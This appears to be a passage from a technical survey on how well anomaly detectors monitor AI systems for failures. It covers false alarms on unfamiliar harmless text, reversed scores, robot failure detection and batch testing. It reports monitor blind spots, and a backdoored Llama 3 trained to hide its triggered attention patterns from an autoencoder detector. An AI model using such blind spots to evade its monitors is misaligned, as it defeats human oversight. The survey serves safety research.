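The comparison puts the single model trained on all six failures at a disadvantage, though, because it flags only 1% of safe conversations, while the six models may each flag 1% and so up to 6% together. Even so, the single model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code. Labelled examples of other failures helped detect tool deception much more than the anomaly scores did, but neither caught much of the insecure code.

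### The cost of harmless novelty

MOOD also includes the 500 harmless Swahili conversations described earlier. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them and was far more sensitive to a change of language than to an assistant that lies about an error. The other ways of adding an anomaly score raised far fewer false alarms on these conversations. With perplexity alone, the monitor flagged 10.9% of them and had a reported average recall of 43.1%. When the researchers instead asked a language model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, the figures were 1.1% and 41.2%.

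These results allow a more realistic version of the earlier base-rate example, with a million conversations from ordinary use, 100 of which are failures. At the reported average recall, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance catches about 45 of the failures, or about 38 if all 100 are of the seven new kinds. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers read more than 200 conversations for each failure they find. The guard model alone would catch about 39, or 31 if all are of the new kinds, with the same number of false alarms, because the threshold fixes that number.

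If 20,000 harmless conversations of a new kind were added, and the monitor flagged them at the same rate as the Swahili ones, it would raise about 19,700 more false alarms. The guard model would raise none on Swahili. The monitor would therefore raise roughly 3,000 additional alarms for each additional failure it caught, even though the new conversations would make up only 2% of the traffic.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, which lowered the rate to 7.6%, would reduce the 19,700 false alarms to about 1,500. Average recall stayed at 44.8%. It may seem odd that so few examples can matter among tens of thousands, but the covariance matrix is very sensitive to extreme points. Suppose n reference conversations have variance 1 in some direction, and m new ones all lie D units out. If m is much smaller than n, the variance becomes about 1 + (m/n)D², so a conversation D units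 out now has the squared distance

D² / (1 + (m/n)D²)

which can never exceed n/m. With n = 40,000, m = 20 and D = 200, the distance falls from 200 to about 44.

By the same calculation, the repaired detector would also treat a harmful conversation in Swahili as much closer to normal. MOOD contains no such conversations, so it can't show whether the repaired detector would miss them. Someone would also have to repeat the repair for each new kind of harmless traffic.

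A different representation might avoid the problem. The detector in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also learns only from safe text, but it reads vectors from separate text encoders instead of a guard model's activations. Ganguly and colleagues report that one version trained on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages. This suggests that a change of language does not have to set off an anomaly detector. But a separate encoder, like the DINOv2 filter for images, cannot reveal how the monitored model reached its answer.

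### Measuring fewer directions

Another way to improve on Mahalanobis distance is to measure only the directions relevant to a given text, since irrelevant ones weaken it. Chen, Kur and colleagues proposed this in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026). They pass each activation, typically a list of about 4,000 numbers, through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which only about 100 are active. Similar texts tend to share their active features. When the researchers sorted safe responses from Llama 3 8B into clusters and looked at the features most often active in each, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in a typical cluster. This is good evidence that normal activations from similar texts occupy a small region.

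The simpler detector groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps the features that are most often active across all of them. It scores a new response by its total difference from the nearest cluster centre on those features. If the centre is (2, 0, 1) and the response is (1, 4, 1), the score is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. A more elaborate version learns a separate set of features for each cluster.

Chen and colleagues used activations from the model that wrote the response, unlike in MOOD. They tested six models on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreak attacks, with about 206,000 safe examples per model as the reference set. Over the five larger models, the simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.904 and the elaborate one 0.909. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.893, and a mixture of several Gaussians 0.903. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached between 0.972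 and 0.993. At a false positive rate of 5%, the simple detector caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe responses, depending on the model, while the linear classifier caught at least 90%.

The advantage over Mahalanobis distance is small, and the paper's own comparisons cast doubt on whether local structure explains it. When the researchers gave each cluster its own most active features, which should suit the theory better, average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Scoring on all features instead of a selection changed AUROC by at most 0.01 on three of the five larger models, but lowered it by about 0.1 on the other two. The mixture of Gaussians, which selects no features, did about as well. Chen and colleagues also prove that their detector can learn the safe region from a manageable number of examples if the clustering is accurate, but they note that this does not establish that unsafe responses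 fall outside the region.

Unfamiliar harmless text caused problems here too. When the test included two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference set, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help, the simple detector's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, so the detector usually rated a random harmful response as more normal than a random harmless one. The false alarm rate on harmless text ranged from 12% to 92%, so the Swahili result seems less likely to be peculiar to one language.

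Harmful responses and unfamiliar harmless ones gathered in different clusters, so the researchers fixed the problem by adjusting the score in each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the simple detector's AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model, about the same as the labelled classifier's in the same test. But the detector had then seen labelled examples of the same kinds of harm that it had to find. The result shows that a few labels can help a lot, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would find harms for which nobody has labels.

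### When harmful text lies closer than normal text

An anomaly score below 0.5 is a strange failure, because the detector picks up a difference but scores it in the wrong direction. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) studies how this happens. It uses nine numbers that summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer as it processes a text. The detector fits a mean and covariance to these numbers for 200 to 250 normal texts, then flags texts that are far from this fit.

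Saghir first had to remove length as a confounder. One existing score, adapted to this setting, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length. Much of the score's apparent success had therefore come from differences in length.

With length matched, a classifier trained on labelled examples used the nine features to detect hate speech in new tweets with an AUROC of 0.644. The distance score, using the same features on the same tweets, got 0.444. A value below 0.5 means the ranking was backward, so the score tended to rate hate speech as less anomalous than ordinary tweets. For toxic conversations, the classifier got 0.656 and the distance score 0.457. The distance score ranked jailbreaks and spam in the right direction, but it was backward again in a later test on ironic tweets, at 0.435.

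The reason is a difference in spread. For any group of texts,

average squared distance from the reference = squared distance of the group's centre + spread within the group

with all distances in units of the reference data's own variation. Suppose normal texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along some direction, so their average squared distance is 1. If hateful texts have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, their centre is farther away, but their average squared distance is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Hateful tweets may simply resemble one another more than ordinary tweets do.

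To test this explanation, Saghir moved the feature points of each harmful group towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of normal texts. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic conversations. For spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's wide spread had made it easier to detect. No single correction therefore works for every group, and a developer needs labelled anomalies to choose the right one. The reversal also doesn't always occur. In ten other evaluations, the score ranked anomalies correctly in five and gave inconclusive results in the other five.

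Even the labelled classifier was weak here, and hate speech is not new to a model trained on much of the internet. But many harmful outputs will also form a narrow, fairly uniform group within very varied normal text, and there is no particular reason to expect a distance score to rank such a group as unusual.

### Accuracy on harmful cases only

*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) reports apparently much better results, detecting harmful cases with 96% accuracy. It fits several detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and autoencoders, to a model's activations and attention patterns on normal text, and raises an alarm if any one of them does.

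That accuracy is the share of harmful cases flagged, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. The combined system's AUROC, which also reflects false alarms, ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. On the activations of Llama 3 8B, the system caught every harmful case but had an AUROC of 0.66, while Mahalanobis distance alone reached 0.89. Combining detectors in this way raises the false alarm rate. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of normal inputs, 18.5% of normal inputs are flagged by at least one.

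The harmful cases were also backdoors, so the test belongs with those on planted anomalies. It does add some evidence about concealment. After Llama 3 was trained further to make triggered and normal attention patterns look alike, an autoencoder using its activations caught 17% of the backdoor cases, down from 100%. Mahalanobis distance still caught every case, and its AUROC stayed at 0.89.

Chaudhary and Barez hope to predict harmful outputs before the model produces them. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports negative results for three ways of predicting a harmful action from a model's internal state, each tested on a different family of models. The probes responded more to the circumstances described in the prompt than to what the model was about to do.

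### Robots that fail by themselves

The best results for a distance score on failures that nobody planted or wrote come from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and predicts a short sequence of movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, June 2026) fitted Mahalanobis distance to the last-layer activations of two such models, using the demonstrations the models were trained on. It fitted the distance separately for each step of the predicted sequence and used the largest value as the score. The detector was built without recordings of failures.

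A second score measures whether the robot keeps to its plans. Each plan predicts more movements than the robot carries out before the next prediction, so successive plans overlap. A robot in trouble often changes its plan abruptly. The researchers tested both scores on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per task for each model. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall.

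| Task | X-VLA, distance | X-VLA, plan changes | π0.5, distance | π0.5, plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stacking | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A random score would get a value equal to the share of attempts that fail. That share differs between models and tasks, so the values are best compared within a row and for one model at a time. Compared this way, the simple check for changing plans usually did as well as the distance score or better. The distance score tended to raise the alarm earlier, and did better when the robot kept repeating the same failed movement. Seligmann and colleagues combine the two, which usually, but not always, gives good results. For π0.5 in the kitchen task, the combination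 scored 0.74, while plan changes alone scored 0.99.

Robots are a favourable case for distance scores. The researchers had trained each model further on demonstrations of the task, so the reference set covered most of normal operation, and a robot in an unfamiliar position often does fail. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparably complete reference set, and it handles many unfamiliar requests well. Seligmann and colleagues expect to miss failures in which a robot calmly stops or confidently ignores its instruction, because its activations can be ordinary and its plan consistent. These failures are also the most similar to the ones people worry about in language models.

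### From test sets to live traffic

Apart from the tests on robots, all tests of these detectors used text that researchers had assembled. Feng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Saghir report no recall or false alarm rate from a monitor in public use. Ganguly and colleagues came closer to public use by building their detector into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, where it slowed text generation by less than 6%. That slowdown is small enough to make such monitoring practical, but the result doesn't show what the monitor would catch. Guard models trained on labelled examples are more developed, and Feng and colleagues describe such classifiers as the most promising current defence against jailbreaks.

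Old recordings stop being representative as live traffic and models change, so *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is designed to be regenerated for each new generation of models. It comes from a different group than MOOD and covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. In tests on 5,200 recordings, the 25 detection methods relied heavily on labelled examples, struggled with subtle anomalies, and did not work consistently from one model to another. Johnston and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in their quirky models.

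One response to the base-rate problem is to test conversations in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from normal traffic, since harmless requests heavily dilute an attacker's queries. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of conversations. In a batch of 10,000, it flags about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. If an attacker's repeated attempts add 60 more flags, the total is about six standard deviations above normal, although any single flag is still more likely to be false than real. The method suits attacks that need many attempts. It would not help with a model that misbehaves once, and a harmless new topic could shift a batch just as much.

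Another response is to have a capable model read the conversations. OpenAI describes using reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, to examine real conversations. The models look for signs in users' reactions, including unintended ones, that the assistant did something wrong. OpenAI reports that the method finds failures in unexpected situations that its tests may not cover, and that it improves as models become more capable. The method needs no reference set of normal activations, and it can handle Swahili text if it uses a model that can read the language. But it depends on the failure leaving some trace in the conversation, and a user who never learns that the assistant emailed out their data will not react to it.
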